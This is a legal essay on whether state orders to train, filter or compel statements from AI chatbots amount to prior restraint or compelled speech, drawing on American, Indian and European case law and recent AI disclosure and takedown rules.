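A French judge who applies the election law decides whether to stop a false claim that people are already sharing. A government with power over an AI model can act sooner. If the developer trains the model never to make the claim, or a filter removes it from every answer, no user sees it and no judge has to consider it.

American, Indian and European courts all treat prior restraints with more suspicion than later penalties. Once something is public, a court can read the exact words and ask what harm they did. An official who rules in advance has to guess, and has reason to err on the side of blocking, because the public will notice harmful speech he allows but not harmless speech he blocks. It is less clear whether an order to train or filter a model counts as a prior restraint, since every law against speech aims to stop people before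 they speak.

### How American law separates restraint from punishment

Jay Near published the *Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis weekly full of antisemitic abuse that accused the police chief and other officials of protecting a gangster. A Minnesota law let judges close any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge barred Near from publishing such a paper again. His only defense would have been to prove that his articles were true and that he had printed them for good motives. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck the law down by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes warned that if it stood, a legislature could make any publisher prove the truth of what he intended to print or stop printing. Libeled officials could sue after publication.

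Hughes allowed a few exceptions, such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, obscenity and incitement to violence. He did not include false statements about officials, which Minnesota said it was stopping.

The Court applied the rule to national security in *New York Times v. United States* (1971). The newspaper had begun publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, and the Nixon administration obtained court orders that halted the series for two weeks. The Court lifted them by six votes to three. Its short opinion relied on a "heavy presumption" against prior restraints, a phrase from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), which concerned informal pressure on book distributors. Justice Stewart would have allowed the ban only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country. Justice White also voted for the newspapers,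 but he pointed out that the government might still prosecute them for publishing the same material.

American courts do tolerate some licensing of speech, on conditions that come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film called *Revenge at Daybreak* in his Baltimore cinema without submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland conceded that the censors would have approved the film, but convicted him for not asking. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction and required three safeguards:

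1. The censor, not the exhibitor, must go to court and prove that the law does not protect the film.
2. Any ban before the court rules must last only for a short, fixed period and do no more than preserve the existing situation.
3. The court must reach a final decision quickly.

The first safeguard matters most in practice. An exhibitor who has to sue will often drop the film because a lawsuit would cost more than the film would earn.

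*Alexander v. United States* (1993) limits what counts as a prior restraint. Ferris Alexander owned more than a dozen adult shops and cinemas in Minnesota. A jury convicted him of obscenity and racketeering offences over four magazines and three videotapes, and the government took his businesses and almost $9 million. It also destroyed his stock, most of which no court had found obscene. Alexander argued that this was a prior restraint. The Court rejected his free speech claim by five votes to four, because he could still open another bookshop the next day with other money. It applied the term only to court and administrative orders that forbid particular communications before they take place. Justice Kennedy wrote in dissent that destroying a bookseller's lawful stock suppresses speech, whether or not it is called a prior restraint.

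The distinction affects how a speaker can challenge a restriction. Someone prosecuted under an unconstitutional statute can raise its unconstitutionality as a defence. Someone who disobeys an unconstitutional injunction usually cannot, so even a speaker who is sure that an injunction is invalid must stay silent until a judge lifts it or risk punishment. In *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967), the Court upheld the contempt convictions of Martin Luther King and other marchers because they had not first asked a judge to lift the injunction.

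### Training a model never to make a claim

Suppose a statute requires every developer to ensure that its model never says vaccines cause autism. The government would call this an ordinary ban, not a prior restraint. Newspaper lawyers remove libellous sentences before an edition goes to print, and nobody thinks that makes libel law a prior restraint. The statute creates no censor and requires no permission. A developer that considers it invalid can release its model unchanged and contest the fine. *Alexander* also refers to orders, not to statutes that apply to everyone. If the prior restraint doctrine covered every law that leads people to prevent their own violations, it would cover nearly all regulation of speech.

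A challenger would reply that the threat of punishment normally leaves the speaker a choice. A journalist who believes a forbidden statement is true, or important enough, can print it and take the risk. Once training has removed a claim from a model, nobody can make that choice when a novelist, student or researcher asks for it. The ban applies to answers that don't yet exist, and it works so well that few cases will reach a judge. Users may not learn that something is missing.

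The closest American ruling supports the challenger. A 2002 Pennsylvania law made internet providers block websites that the state identified as containing child pornography. The providers also blocked unrelated sites that shared an address or domain with the illegal ones. In *Center for Democracy & Technology v. Pappert* (2004), a federal judge found that they had blocked more than 1.1 million innocent sites while blocking fewer than 400 unlawful ones. He held the law unconstitutional, partly because it restrained speech in advance without the procedures that the Supreme Court requires. Other courts don't have to follow the decision, because it comes from a trial court. Still, the state lost even though it was targeting criminal material, and the case for blocking such material is much stronger than the case for blocking a disputed claim.

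The better view is that whether a rule is a prior restraint depends on what the government commands. A general law that requires a result and punishes developers who don't achieve it is an ordinary ban, even if every developer responds by filtering. An order that tells one named company to suppress one claim closely fits *Alexander*'s definition of a prior restraint. A law that dictates how developers must achieve the result is somewhere between the two. It is closer to a prior restraint if officials can keep adding claims to a list, because each addition forbids a communication before it occurs.

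An order to retrain is also harder to reconcile with *Freedman* than an order to filter. A developer can switch off a filter on the day a court rules against the government. To undo post-training, the developer would have to restore an older version of the model and lose any later improvements, so the restraint could hardly be brief and provisional.

Calling the rule a prior restraint matters more for speech the state may punish than for claims the First Amendment protects, because a content-based ban on protected claims already faces strict scrutiny. A man whom a chatbot falsely calls a thief can sue for defamation, but he normally cannot get an order suppressing the statement before a court has found it defamatory. After that finding, many lower courts will allow a narrow injunction against repeating it. A state's order about a model's training would be easiest to defend if it followed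 such a judgment and covered only that statement.

### Three designs for the same rule

A legislature that wanted to keep the vaccine claim out of chatbots could require official approval before a model's release. The Chinese system of registration and test questions works roughly this way. In the United States, the regulator would have to go to court each time it refused approval and prove that the model's answers were unprotected speech. It would rarely succeed, because speech doesn't lose protection just for being false. Developers also update their models often, and each new version would have to wait for approval.

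The government could argue that it was licensing a product, as it licenses medicines. That argument is plausible if the examiners test whether a model helps people build weapons, but it fails if they reject a model for its output about employment figures. Judges have applied *Freedman* to software once. Export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, to get a licence before he could post an encryption program online. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the rules were a prior restraint without the necessary safeguards. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the ruling has no force as precedent.

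The legislature could instead require an output filter. This is easier to defend than an approval requirement because the model can reach the public without waiting for approval. The filter's validity would depend on who decides what it blocks. It would meet most of the concerns raised in *Freedman* if it blocked only statements that a court has found unlawful, notified the user, and offered a quick way to challenge a block. Letting a health ministry update the filter every week would not address any of those concerns.

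Fines for specific outputs avoid the prior restraint doctrine because the state acts after the model has answered, when a judge can read the answer. The developer decides how cautious to be and can defend an answer it thinks is lawful. The fine would still have to survive the objections about falsity, fault and clarity.

A federal duty to remove non-consensual sexual deepfakes shows that the designs can overlap. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* reports that platforms must take an image down within 48 hours of a request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, and that each violation can cost $53,088. The duty begins only after someone has published the image and the person it depicts has complained. But a penalty that large gives a platform the same reason to remove doubtful posts as India's fact check rule would have.

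### India's newspapers and films

India's Supreme Court ruled on prior restraint in its first months. In 1950 the chief commissioner of Delhi ordered the *Organiser*, a Hindu nationalist weekly, to submit for approval anything it planned to print about relations between religious communities or about Pakistan. He exempted material from official sources and news agencies, so the paper could print the government's account without approval but not its own. The Court set the order aside in *Brij Bhushan v. State of Delhi*. It lifted a ban on the circulation of a left-wing journal the same day in *Romesh Thappar v. State of Madras*.

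Parliament responded in 1951 by adding public order to the permitted grounds for restricting speech. The Court then took a more flexible view in *Virendra v. State of Punjab* (1957), which arose from a dispute over the use of Hindi. It upheld a power to stop newspapers printing material on the dispute, because each ban could last no more than two months and the newspaper could object to it. It struck down a power to keep newspapers out of the state, because that power had no time limit and gave publishers no way to object. The time limit and the right to object resemble *Freedman*'s conditions, except that an Indian official can impose the ban first and need not go to court.

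*R. Rajagopal v. State of Tamil Nadu* (1994) is more useful against a truth mandate. A Tamil magazine planned to serialise the autobiography of Auto Shankar, a murderer on death row, who described his dealings with senior officials. The head of the state's prisons denied that Shankar had written it in jail and told the magazine to stop. The Supreme Court held that officials cannot block a publication in advance on the ground that it may defame them. They may sue afterwards, but if the story concerns their official conduct, they must prove that it was false and that the publisher recklessly disregarded the truth. After that ruling, a ministry could not easily order a chatbot to suppress corruption allegations, even if it was sure they were false. A rumour that might start a riot would fall under *Virendra* instead.

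The Court applied the same caution to judges in *Bloomberg v. Zee* (2024), when it set aside a pretrial order requiring the news company to take down an article about an Indian broadcaster. It warned lower courts against such orders unless the article is malicious or plainly false.

Films are an exception. In *K. A. Abbas v. Union of India* (1970), India's Supreme Court upheld advance censorship of films because it believed that moving pictures stir emotions more deeply than print. A government could use that reasoning for AI video, but would have more trouble applying it to a chatbot's written answers, which people read much as they would a newspaper.

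### A permit for unreliable models

For two weeks in 2024, India's government asked for something close to approval before AI models were released. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024), the episode began when a journalist asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist.

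On March 1, 2024, India's technology ministry issued an advisory, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). Before offering "under-testing / unreliable" AI models to Indian users, providers had to get the "explicit permission of the Government of India" and label the output as fallible. Platforms also had to ensure that AI did not permit bias or threaten the integrity of elections. The ministry asked for a compliance report within 15 days and mentioned possible prosecution.

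This licence depended on accuracy and had none of the features that make a licence tolerable. The advisory set no deadline for the ministry's decision and offered no appeal. It did not define "unreliable", and PSA Legal's *Analysis* points out that India had no testing standard, certificate or recognised laboratory for showing that a model was reliable. Every language model makes mistakes, so officials could have demanded an application for any model, even if their only objection was to an answer it gave about the Prime Minister.

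The ministry also lacked clear authority. Article 19(2) lets the state restrict speech only by law, and advisories are not binding rules, as IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains. Start-ups protested that the requirement could kill their businesses, and the government's attempts to clarify it "muddied the waters further", according to *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024).

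The ministry replaced the advisory on March 15. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) records that the new version dropped the requirements for permission and a compliance report. A developer could now release an unreliable model as long as it told users that the output might be wrong. The ministry kept the duty to label AI-generated content and extended the advisory to platforms of all sizes. No court ruled on the first version. If a government revived it, it would be hard to defend as necessary, because the second version pursues the same aim by much milder means.

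### Takedown notices and automatic blocking

Indian officials have two main ways to remove online content. Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government block material on listed grounds, with written reasons and review by a committee. The Supreme Court upheld that section in *Shreya Singhal* because of these safeguards. Under section 79(3)(b), a platform loses its safe harbour protection if it leaves material online after the government notifies it that someone is using the material for an unlawful act. Many central and state agencies send these notices through Sahyog, an online portal that the government wrote into its rules in October 2025. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, predicted that Sahyog would become "the primary censorship tool" because it is faster and involves no hearing, independent review or publication, according to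 Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026).

The government disagrees. Digital India, an official website, describes the amendments that took effect on November 15, 2025, as safeguards that make removal transparent, proportionate and accountable. One requires a senior officer to issue removal notices, but officials may not always follow it. In *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026), a freelance journalist says that police inspectors sent both notices he received and that their superiors knew nothing about them. Singh also reports that Meta restricted more than 41,000 items in India in the second half of 2025, nearly three times as many as a year earlier.

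A takedown happens after a post is published, so it is not a prior restraint in the strict sense. But it comes before any judge has found the post unlawful, which is the main thing *Freedman* guards against. Patel records that critics of the fact check unit made a similar complaint in the Bombay case, arguing that the rule gave people no chance to defend their posts.

In July 2026 the Supreme Court took a first step towards deciding whether the notices are valid. The government had asked it to take over the pending High Court challenges. Three judges called for replies and suspended four cases in the meantime, in the Supreme Court of India's *Union of India v. Digipub News India Foundation* (2026). Two were appeals in Karnataka, including X's, and two were in Bombay, including Kamra's. The government wants the Court to rule on the constitutionality of section 79(3)(b) itself, according to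 Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026). The judges gave no view on that question in their two-page order.

Another High Court has since given users more protection. Police in Haryana had Facebook block the entire page of a local news company, saying that one of its directors was using the page to intimidate the victim in an extortion case. On October 5, 2026, Justice Tribhuvan Dahiya of the Punjab and Haryana High Court set the notice aside because the officer who sent it was too junior. Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* reports that he also held that officials must send the user a copy of any notice they send to a platform. The rules do not mention this duty, but he considered it necessary to make them constitutional. *'Social Media Users Must Get Copies Of Content Blocking Orders'* (Mehta, 2026) reports that he ordered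 the page back online within 24 hours.

The Karnataka High Court had earlier held that the government need not involve users when it blocks their content, partly because the users had not come to court themselves. *Karnataka High Court Ruling on Content Blocking* (2025) gives a critical account of this reasoning. Dahiya's reasoning is more convincing, because people can hardly challenge an order that nobody has told them about. But even his rule gives the user notice without a hearing, and the post stays down while she objects. The rule would also be difficult to apply to a chatbot. An order to filter a claim affects everyone who might ask about it later, and officials can't send copies to people they can't identify, so they would have to publish the order.

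India already requires some AI tools to block output before a user receives it. Rules in force since February 20, 2026, require services that offer such tools to use technical measures that stop people from creating unlawful synthetic content, including deceptive false depictions of real people and events (SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and Intermediary Compliance* (2026)). The duty covers realistic audio and images, not written answers. The same rules cut the time for obeying some takedown orders from 36 hours to three. The Internet Freedom Foundation argued that such deadlines leave no room for human review and push platforms towards automation (NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026)).

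Two cases filed in Delhi test how automated removal works in practice. Rule 4(4) requires large platforms to use automated tools to find and remove material "exactly identical" to content they have already restricted under legal orders. Manu Jain, an official of the opposition Congress party's youth wing, alleges that Meta's system instead blocks posts that contain the name or photograph of the party's leader in parliament, Rahul Gandhi. His examples, reported by Jha (2026) in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court*, include birthday wishes and a wedding invitation. The legal news site LiveLaw (2026) filed the other case after losing two Instagram videos about Supreme Court hearings. Nobody has yet proved how Meta's system chose the posts, but if Jain is right, a rule that allowed only exact copies to be blocked has led Meta to filter posts by a politician's name.

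### Europe's closer look at advance bans

The European Convention does not prohibit prior restraints. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), two newspapers had reported allegations from *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer, and English courts barred them from publishing more. The European Court of Human Rights said the dangers of prior restraints call for "the most careful scrutiny", especially for news, which can lose all its value after a short delay. By 14 votes to 10, it accepted the ban for the period before the book appeared in the United States. It unanimously found that the ban violated the Convention after that, since the information was no longer secret. A similar question would arise if a state ordered chatbots to suppress a claim that anyone could find with a search engine.

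*Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012) concerned a block that covered far more than its target. A Turkish court wanted to block one website that insulted the memory of Atatürk, the country's founder. The telecommunications authority said the only way to do this was to block Google Sites, the service that hosted the website, and the court agreed. Ahmet Yıldırım, a doctoral student, lost access to his own academic site, which had nothing to do with the case. The Strasbourg court found a violation. It held that such bans require a legal framework that limits them tightly and allows effective judicial review, and it faulted the Turkish courts for not asking whether a narrower measure would work.

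Germany is stricter about licensing. The Basic Law states that "there shall be no censorship", and the Constitutional Court reads this as an absolute ban on requiring official approval of content before publication, which no public interest can override. A German authority therefore could not require a developer to clear its model's political answers before release. But the ban is narrow and probably would not cover a filter that the developer runs itself, which a court would assess for proportionality.

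For filters, the most important European judgment is Case C-401/19, *Poland v. Parliament and Council* (2022). The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large platforms use their best efforts to keep users from uploading works that copyright owners have identified. Poland argued that this forced platforms to install filters and so censored lawful speech. The Court of Justice agreed that large platforms had no realistic alternative to filtering and that the duty limited freedom of expression. It upheld the directive anyway, because the legislature had attached safeguards:

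- Platforms must not block lawful uploads, such as quotations and parodies, so a filter that cannot adequately tell lawful from unlawful material is not allowed.
- Copyright owners must first supply the information needed to recognise their works.
- A platform need not block anything that it could judge unlawful only by making its own independent assessment.
- Users can complain, and a human being must review the complaint.

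A truth filter would struggle with nearly all of these. A copyright filter compares an upload with a reference copy of a song, but a filter for false claims has to work out what a sentence means, because "some parents believe that vaccines cause autism" can introduce either a warning or a refutation. The government could supply a list of claims, but matching a new answer to the list would often require the independent assessment that the Court ruled out. A filter that blocks one exact sentence might be allowed, but a model could express the same idea in many other ways.

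In decision 2020-801 DC, the French Constitutional Council struck down the main parts of a law against online hate, partly because of how quickly websites had to remove material. One provision gave websites an hour to remove what the authorities considered terrorist propaganda or child pornography, with a penalty of a year in prison and a €250,000 fine. The Council objected that the authorities alone decided what was illegal and that a website had no time to get a ruling from a judge. Another provision gave platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful hate speech after a user reported it. The Council thought that platforms facing a fine for each failure would remove whatever people reported, lawful or not.

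In 2022 France's Constitutional Council accepted a one-hour deadline for removing terrorist material under an EU regulation. By then, French law let a website challenge a removal order before a court that had to rule within 72 hours. So the Council will tolerate very fast removal of a narrow class of dangerous material if a court can review the order soon afterward. India's three-hour deadline covers far more kinds of material, including defamation.

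### How many lawful answers a filter blocks

Suppose a government requires a filter against officially false claims, and a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 1 percent, or 10,000, contain such a claim. The filter blocks 95 percent of these, or 9,500, and lets the other 500 through. It also wrongly blocks 2 percent of the remaining 990,000 answers, or 19,800. About 68 percent of the 29,300 blocked answers are therefore lawful.

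The filter sounds accurate, yet most of what it blocks is lawful, because lawful answers outnumber false ones by 99 to 1. The result changes a great deal with the rates:

| Answers that are officially false | False answers caught | Lawful answers flagged | Total blocked, per million | Lawful share of blocked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 2% | 29,300 | 68% |
| 1% | 99% | 2% | 29,700 | 67% |
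| 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 10,490 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 2% | 20,930 | 95% |
| 10% | 95% | 2% | 113,000 | 16% |

The filter improves mainly by flagging fewer lawful answers, since catching more of the false ones barely helps. In the first example, it has to flag less than about 1 percent of lawful answers before most of the answers it blocks are false. The filter performs worse when the forbidden claim is rarer, so if a government bans a fringe theory that models almost never repeat, the filter will mainly block answers that are not about the theory or that explain why it is wrong.

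In court, the government would stress that 98 percent of lawful answers get through, and the challenger would stress that two thirds of the blocked answers are lawful. Both figures are correct. A judge assessing proportionality has to decide whether stopping 9,500 false answers is worth losing 19,800 lawful ones, which depends on how much harm the false answers would cause. Many judges would accept the loss if the false answers gave parents a dangerous dose of a children's medicine, but few would accept it to suppress a disputed claim about job growth.

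The mistakes may also be concentrated in one subject, which the average doesn't show. A filter for the vaccine claim will rarely flag a recipe, but it may flag many answers that discuss vaccines and autism accurately. If only 20,000 of the lawful answers concern that subject and all 19,800 errors fall among them, the filter blocks 99 percent of the lawful answers about it. The official list may also be wrong. If a tenth of the 9,500 answers that the filter correctly matched to the list were true, the number of wrongly blocked answers would rise to 20,750, or 71 percent of all blocked answers.

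Human review can correct some of these mistakes, but it takes time. Checking 29,300 blocked answers at one minute each would take about 488 hours, or 61 eight-hour working days, for every million answers the chatbot gives. The review would also come too late for a user who needed the answer at once.

These rates are invented, and a government that wanted to defend a real filter would need to measure that filter's rates on ordinary conversations before making it compulsory. The penalty would then affect those rates, because a developer that pays heavily for each false answer and nothing for blocking a lawful one will make its filter more sensitive. If that raised the share of false answers caught from 95 to 99 percent but the share of lawful answers flagged from 2 to 5 percent, the filter would block 59,400 answers per million, 83 percent of them lawful.

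## When the state makes a model say something

An output filter removes sentences from a model's answers, but a government may also want to add them. American courts treat such a requirement as a burden on speech even when the added words are true, and how heavy they consider the burden depends on what the state wants said. For example, the state could order a chatbot that discusses a war to present the defence ministry's casualty figures as correct. It could instead let the chatbot answer freely but require a banner saying that officials dispute the answer, or make the developer publish the sources of the training text.

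An American court would almost certainly reject the order about casualty figures and would probably accept a well-drafted requirement to publish facts about the model. Much of the current litigation concerns warnings and labels, and judges disagree about which test applies to them.

### Stating the government's view as one's own

In 1942 West Virginia's board of education required every pupil to salute the flag and recite the pledge of allegiance. Jehovah's Witnesses regard the salute as worship of an image, and schools expelled their children for refusing. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled for the children by six votes to three. Justice Jackson wrote that no official may "prescribe what shall be orthodox" in matters of opinion. His reasoning did not depend on the children's religion, so pupils who objected to the pledge for other reasons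 could also refuse.

*Wooley v. Maynard* (1977) extended the rule to a slogan nobody would have mistaken for the speaker's own. George Maynard covered the motto "Live Free or Die" on his New Hampshire number plate and spent 15 days in jail after refusing to pay the fines. The state argued that the motto helped police recognise passenger cars. The Court said the arrangement of letters and numbers already did that, and held that the state could not make Maynard carry its message on his property.

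These cases concerned individual conscience, which a software company can hardly claim. *Hurley*, the parade case, largely overcomes that difficulty, because the Court said there that businesses may also choose what not to say, and that this freedom covers facts as well as opinions. The Court had already applied this freedom to facts in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988). North Carolina required professional fundraisers to tell people, before asking for money, what share of recent donations had reached the charities. The figure was accurate and donors might well have wanted it, but the Court struck the rule down, partly because the state could publish the figures itself.

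So the order about casualty figures would face strict scrutiny even if the ministry's count were correct. The order is also more deceptive than New Hampshire's motto, because a driver behind Maynard's car could see that the state had issued the plate, while a chatbot's user would take the ministry's figure for the model's own answer.

India's Supreme Court followed *Barnette* in *Bijoe Emmanuel v. State of Kerala* (1986), ordering a school to take back three Jehovah's Witness children who had stood for the national anthem but would not sing it. The European Court of Human Rights has been more cautious. In *Gillberg v. Sweden* (2012), it did not rule out a right to stay silent under Article 10, but left the question to be decided case by case. A developer challenging an order in that court would do better to argue that the order was unnecessary, and to cite the court's ruling against Russia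 for punishing people who contradicted the Defence Ministry.

### The lenient test for plain facts

Strict scrutiny would endanger many of the laws that require sellers to disclose ingredients, prices and risks. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) created the exception that protects them. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. Under the ruling, a state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

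Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that when *Zauderer* does not apply, courts start from strict scrutiny if a law dictates what someone must say. For commercial speech, many courts instead use the intermediate test from *Central Hudson*. Most disclosure laws survive under *Zauderer*, so much of the argument in these cases is about whether that test applies.

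*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made it harder for states to defend compelled disclosures under *Zauderer*. California required licensed crisis pregnancy centres, which try to dissuade women from having abortions, to post a notice about free or low-cost state programmes that included abortion. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the state. It refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic".

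California also required unlicensed centres to disclose that they were unlicensed. This requirement failed even though it concerned a fact about the centres themselves. California had shown only a hypothetical harm, and a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word statement in type at least as large, in as many as 13 languages. A company whose chatbot had to attach a long notice to a one-line answer could raise the same objection.

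*NIFLA* also left the word "uncontroversial" with two possible meanings. Nobody disputed that California ran the programmes, but the subject was divisive. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit upheld graphic warnings on cigarette packets, but said a statement can be controversial either because its truth is unsettled or because its subject is a live political dispute. This is a problem for a government that wants to label false claims, because the claims it most wants to label are often both contradicted by the evidence and politically disputed.

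The majority in *NIFLA* did say that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings. It gave no test for recognising them.

### Reports about moderation and training data

California's AB 587 made large social media companies report twice a year on how they moderated content. They had to say whether and how their rules defined hate speech, extremism, misinformation and similar categories, and to give figures on the posts they had acted against. A district judge upheld the law under *Zauderer*, but in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to the reporting requirement and blocked it. The court reasoned that a company cannot explain what it counts as misinformation without taking a position on a disputed subject. But it suggested that a state could require a company to publish its existing policies. California settled with X the following year and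 gave up enforcing the blocked parts.

A legislature interested in how models treat disputed claims could learn something from this. A duty to publish the system prompt asks for a document that already exists. A duty to report how the model handles "misinformation" makes the developer sort its answers into the state's categories, which is what went wrong in *X Corp.*

A lawsuit over California's AB 2013 is now testing how these rules apply to AI developers. The law requires developers to post a summary of their training data covering 12 topics, including the data's sources, its size and whether it includes personal information. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the state was targeting training data to influence what the company's models said. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law.

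Bernal found no such attempt in the statute. xAI's quotation about biased data came from a labour federation that supported the bill. He saw nothing political in a consumer's wish to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He treated the summary as commercial speech because it helps people choose between models. But he applied *Central Hudson*, the stricter of the two commercial speech tests, because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning later if evidence showed that the summaries were of little use or that the state had asked for too much.

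The requirement that developers say whether they cleaned or modified the data, and for what purpose, seems more open to challenge than the other 11 topics. Removing duplicate pages is a technical matter, but a developer that removed conspiracy theories would have to explain an editorial judgement to the state, and it might reasonably object.

xAI has appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). California answers that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. Free speech advocates are not all on xAI's side. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* announces a brief in support of the law, on the view that AI companies should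 not be the ones to decide what the public learns about their systems. The Ninth Circuit has yet to rule.

A decision about greenhouse gases probably indicates how it will approach the case. On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on two California climate laws and divided the required disclosures by what a company would have to know or judge to make them. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) sets out the result:

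- A company's own emissions, and those from the energy it buys, are commercial speech. The duty to report them passed intermediate scrutiny because investors can use accurate figures.
- Emissions by suppliers and customers are other people's conduct. The court applied strict scrutiny, and the duty failed because companies would have to rely on information from others or on estimates.
- Reports on climate-related financial risk also failed strict scrutiny, because they call for predictions and value-laden judgements on a contested political subject.

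The ruling is preliminary, but it helps California defend AB 2013, since a developer's account of its own training data looks most like a company's account of its own emissions. For disclosures about accuracy, the same reasoning suggests that a state could probably make a developer publish its model's score on a named test the developer had already run, but would have much more trouble requiring an estimate of how many voters the model will mislead next year.

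Sokhansanj and Arnold had proposed a similar distinction in June. They thought judges were more suspicious of disclosures that suggest a product is harmful than of disclosures that explain how it works, and they advised legislators to ask for facts instead of judgements. They presented this as a pattern, not as doctrine, and it has exceptions. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley rule requiring shops to warn that carrying a phone in a pocket might exceed federal guidelines for radiation exposure. The warning suggested a danger, but it also reported the content of existing federal guidelines.

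### Health warnings on social media

Proposed warnings about AI answers resemble the health warnings that several states have ordered for social media, which have fared poorly in court so far. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring platforms to show minors notices about how social media affects their health. In November 2025 a federal judge in the District of Colorado blocked the law in *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), treating the notices as non-commercial speech by companies that probably have speech rights. The judge praised the state's aim. But Colorado could have warned minors directly or rewarded platforms that gave notices voluntarily, according to CPR News' *Federal court pauses Colorado law requiring social media warnings for younger users* (2025).

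California's warning law, AB 56, is due to take effect in January 2027. The required warning attributes its message about mental health to the US Surgeon General. NetChoice, the trade group that won in Colorado, sued in October 2026, arguing that the state may not make services "act as a mouthpiece" (Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*). It has brought similar suits against Minnesota and New York. Minnesota's warning would appear to every user on every visit, according to NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026).

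Eighteen attorneys general from both parties have told the appeals court in the Colorado case that the notices state facts about a product. *Attorney General Bonta Throws Support Behind Colorado* (2026) calls the notices "fact-based". That argument deserves more attention than the trial judge's ruling suggests, because a warning that a service may be addictive concerns the service itself, unlike the abortion notice in *NIFLA*. The argument is weak on evidence, however, because researchers still disagree about how much harm social media causes and to whom.

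A court may reject a state's warning about a disputed scientific claim even if the warning mentions the opposing view. California wanted a cancer warning on products containing the weedkiller glyphosate. An agency of the World Health Organization had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, but the US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected even a revised warning that mentioned the federal agency's view, because the warning as a whole still conveyed that the product was dangerous.

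### Official orthodoxy in professional advice

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) greatly weakens any government argument that a chatbot giving medical advice should at least have to follow medical consensus, as doctors do. Colorado barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, while allowing them to affirm it. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the ban as it applied to her. The Court held, eight to one, that the law discriminated by viewpoint and that the lower courts should have examined it far more strictly.

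Justice Gorsuch pointed out that psychiatrists once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder. Colorado's reasoning would have allowed a state at that time to forbid counsellors to tell gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. "Medical consensus, too, is not static", he wrote. The case concerned a ban on speech, but the same objection applies to an order requiring a model to state the consensus as its own view.

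*Chiles* left the exceptions in place. Gorsuch repeated that states may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech. He also explained that strict scrutiny does not usually apply to informed consent, the duty to tell patients about a procedure's risks, because the speech accompanies a physical act that would be an assault without consent. Daily Journal's *When professional speech loses its regulatory guardrails and patient protections weaken* goes too far in arguing that every such duty must now meet strict scrutiny. But a chatbot performs no physical procedure, so a state could not easily use the informed consent exception to justify requiring a notice on its advice.

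Critics make a stronger point about dangerous advice. One, in a SCOTUSblog essay, asks whether a state could still forbid therapists to recommend suicide. Part of Gorsuch's answer was that patients can sue for malpractice, which requires proof of injury. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, added that a law regulating the content of health advice without favouring a viewpoint would raise a harder question. A requirement to tell users that no clinician has reviewed an answer could be such a law if it applied regardless of what the answer recommended.

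### Labels that say where content came from

India and the European Union have chosen labels that avoid most of these disputes. India's February 2026 rules require services that create realistic synthetic images, video or audio to label the output prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent data identifying its origin. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer.

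Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, divides disclosure duties between the developers of AI systems and the people who use them. Developers must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark generated output so that software can detect it. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose it, but if the work is evidently satirical or artistic, the disclosure can be made in a way that does not spoil it. AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest also needs a disclosure, unless a human has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

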